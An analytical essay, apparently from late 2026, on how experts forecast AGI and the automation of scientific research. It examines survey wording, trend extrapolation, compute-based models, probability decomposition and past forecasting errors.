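| Legg, November 2026 | Will "Minimal AGI" arrive before 2028? | Over 50%; provisionally 65% | Ability |

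None of these people estimates how likely scientists are to actually hand all their research to machines. Clark comes closest, because he describes research with no human involved as something that "happens". But he explains this as a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own successor, which is a claim about ability. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model first, within a year or two, because the most advanced models cost much more.

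The panel's median of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives this century. The panel gave that an 80% chance, and a median marks a 50% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. The AGI in these forecasts could still fail at a tenth of the desk tasks in every occupation, and for a scientist those tasks might include choosing the research question.

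### What the respondents read

The gap between 2047 and 2116 in the AI Impacts survey is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. The 2047 forecast is for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2116 forecast, from a different group of researchers, is for when all occupations are automatable, meaning that machines "could be built" to do any of them better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

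*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the later date requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but the question was only about ability. Some respondents may have considered deployment despite the instruction, because the word "occupation" brings employers, unions and licences to mind.

An earlier version of the survey, with 352 researchers, had the same problem. Karnofsky points out that its median forecasts were about 2061 for machines doing every task, 2104 for automating AI research, and 2138 for automating all occupations. AI researchers seem to have expected their own job to last for four decades after machines could do every task. Random subsets of the researchers answered each question, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the group's answers were inconsistent, and Karnofsky infers that the researchers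 weren't thinking very hard.

The way analysts combine the answers also matters. The 2047 figure comes from fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and averaging the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two wordings and reports the median expert, who gave a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. About a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 a chance of 1% or less, and when people disagree this much, the mean and the median can differ a great deal. For example, if five experts give chances of 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% and 95%, the mean is 38% and the median is 20%.

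The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability and later corrected (*Introducing LEAP*). The two can be very different. For example, a panellist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23% but see no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid".

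### Trends, surveys and models

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs a measure that rises steadily and a reason to think that reaching a certain level will matter. Karnofsky compared this to heating water. There are no bubbles at 150°F, but someone who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict when they will appear. He doubted that anyone could find such a scale for how impressive AI is. Computers beat the best chess players years before they could reliably tell cats from dogs, and his friends in AI research disagreed about whether a given result was huge or minor.

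In one path Karnofsky considered, AI would first do whatever a person can do in one second, then whatever takes ten seconds, and so on. METR's time horizon now tracks progress in roughly this way. The horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, and it would have to double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would happen in August 2028 if it doubled every four months, or in May 2030 at the earlier pace of every seven months. But nobody knows whether a horizon of one working year would be enough to automate science, and a model with that horizon would still fail at half of the year-long tasks.

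A survey is useful if many people have thought about the question separately and their errors partly cancel out, which is doubtful for dates far in the future. Estimates of when AI could do all human tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys was important news, but an estimate that moves so far in about a year was not very firm. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, so experts' dates have moved later and then earlier again, although the questions and the people surveyed differed.

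Experts also tend to be too sure of their own answers. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answers to questions about AI's progress by 2027. For one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow that no result could fall within more than half of them. Optimists and sceptics were both overconfident. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in its forecasts, so a median alone doesn't show how widely their views differ.

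A third approach is to model what it would take to train such an AI. Most of these models are based on computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computing the training would need, perhaps by comparison with the human brain, then projects when somebody could afford it. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing available for the largest training run grows fourfold every year. If the AI needs 1,000 times as much as today's largest run, it arrives in about five years. If it needs a million times as much, it arrives in about ten. So a forecaster who is wrong about the requirement by a factor of 1,000 misses the date by only five years, as long as growth continues at that rate. If growth slowed to a doubling each year after the first five years, meeting the larger requirement would take about 15 years.

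*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing both have central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Those dates are earlier than the ones in surveys of researchers and later than Legg and Hassabis expect. Unlike a survey, a model based on computing lets readers see which assumption produces the date and test a different one, but it predicts only when somebody could train the AI.

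### When a forecast affects the outcome

A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could still be wrong about when people will use it, because people can respond to the forecast. An investor who believes that AI will do research by 2028 may pay for the computers that make it possible, while a legislator who believes the same thing may vote for a law that delays it. The forecaster can't easily correct for these responses without knowing who will believe the forecast.

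Karnofsky himself gives the example of people who looked at the first COVID-19 case counts in January 2020 and extrapolated to overflowing hospitals. Their reasoning was sound, but governments then closed schools and offices, partly because of such projections, and this reduced infections. Someone who later found fewer patients than projected could not conclude that the projection had been wrong. The same would be true if Clark's date passed after governments had agreed to a pause.

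This gives forecasters a reason to state their assumptions. The forecast "AI will be able to do this by 2028 if companies keep spending at the present rate" remains meaningful if the companies stop spending, whereas "AI will do this by 2028" mixes a claim about technology with a guess about what investors, governments and the companies themselves will decide.

### Ability, money and permission

A forecaster can make the guess explicit by splitting it into parts. For machines to do all the research in a large field, such as chemistry, by a given date, somebody must be able to build them in time, using them must be worth the money, and nobody with the power to block them may do so. Suppose the chance that the machines can be built by then is 0.7, the chance that they are worth paying for if so is 0.8, and the chance that nobody blocks them if both of those hold is 0.6. The chance of full automation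 is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34.

These numbers are illustrative, and so are the others in this table.

| | Able by the date | Worth paying for, if able | Not blocked, if able and worth paying for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Higher | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The views in the top and bottom rows differ by no more than 0.4 on any one factor, yet a person holding one would call full automation unlikely and a person holding the other would expect it. News about AI's abilities can settle only part of their disagreement. If everyone became certain that sufficiently capable AI would be built, the middle estimate would rise from 0.34 to 0.48, and the remaining uncertainty would be about money and permission.

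Each later chance must be conditional on the earlier ones, or multiplying them gives the wrong answer. If there is a 0.7 chance that the machine exists and a 0.8 chance that it is worth buying if it does, the overall chance of a machine worth buying is 0.56. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.56 would give 0.39, which is too low because it counts the risk of technical failure twice.

The estimate for permission can also err in the opposite direction, by being too high. Few governments bother to forbid something that doesn't work, so suppose there is a 0.95 chance that nobody blocks the machines in the cases where they are impossible or not worth buying. The overall chance that nobody blocks them is then 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.95, or about 0.75. Using 0.75 in the product would raise the result from 0.34 to 0.42. That would be a mistake, because more than half of the 0.75 comes from cases where the machines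 are impossible or not worth buying.

A machine that first worked in December 2049 could hardly have taken over chemistry by 2050, since laboratories would need time to buy and install it. Forecasters can allow for this delay by lowering the second factor or by setting an earlier date by which the machine must work. They can also split a forecast into too many parts. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a result of only 35%, and a forecaster who lists every obstacle but forgets the ways around them will make almost anything look unlikely.

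Some forecasters have begun to ask about the separate parts. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that this would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These researchers evidently expected a long delay between the arrival of such machines and their full effect. On permission, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey question about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

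Conditional questions are harder to answer well than ordinary ones. They are also harder to score, because a forecast can't be checked if its condition is never met. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely rapid progress would be if AI achieved certain results in tests, and found that participants understood the terms differently. AI systems may eventually help, since they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

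### Too early in 1958, too late in 2025

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would be the world chess champion. They knew the field well, having already written a program that proved theorems in logic. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

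The prediction about theorems came true in 1996 or 2026, depending on what "important" means. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. Most mathematicians had no use for the result, but it was new, and people had tried and failed to prove it. If it is too minor to count, the prediction came true with the AI proofs of 2026, 58 years late. Simon and Newell were right that a machine could prove an important theorem, but having a working program did very little to help them predict when.

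Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

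Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 60%. Todd put it at 7% by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the advances, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

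Coding forecasts fared little better. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. That makes the result less dramatic than it sounds, but the experts had expected it to take five years. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians for all three groups were between 3 and 4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

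Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every few months. A model that starts at 2% will then score about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. Someone who saw it go from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each time would predict 14% after five more steps, but the score would be 57%.

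Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most predictions in another set were close. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, the forecasters were 20 points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same exercise underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The 2016 survey gave contradictory long-range dates but did reasonably well over a shorter period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

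Todd's scoring may also exaggerate the bias a little because he did it in October 2026. He could already count an end-of-year forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't yet count one as too high, because AI still had two months to catch up. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may prove too high. But timing can't explain the largest misses. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

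### From benchmarks to laboratories

These misses are a good reason to doubt claims that AI is about to stop improving at tasks with a clear score. They are also a reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, especially for AI research and mathematics. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, and AI went within months from high scores on FrontierMath to solving open problems.

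That step was unusually easy in mathematics, though, because benchmark problems and open conjectures both have answers that people can check. No similar step leads from a programming test to deciding which battery material deserves three years of work, or to noticing that a strange reading came from a blocked nozzle. Forecasters who were too cautious about benchmarks may also be too cautious about this kind of judgment, but we can't infer by how much from their record on benchmarks.

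Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, but their record on its use and economic effects is mixed. By Todd's count, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

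Almost all of these scores cover periods of two years or less, and it will be a long time before anyone can score a forecast for 2050. In the meantime, forecasters could learn more from questions about laboratories, such as how likely it is that by 2030 a robot laboratory will run for a year without human repairs, choose its own questions within a broad field, and produce results that outside scientists confirm. They could separately ask how many laboratories would buy such a system.
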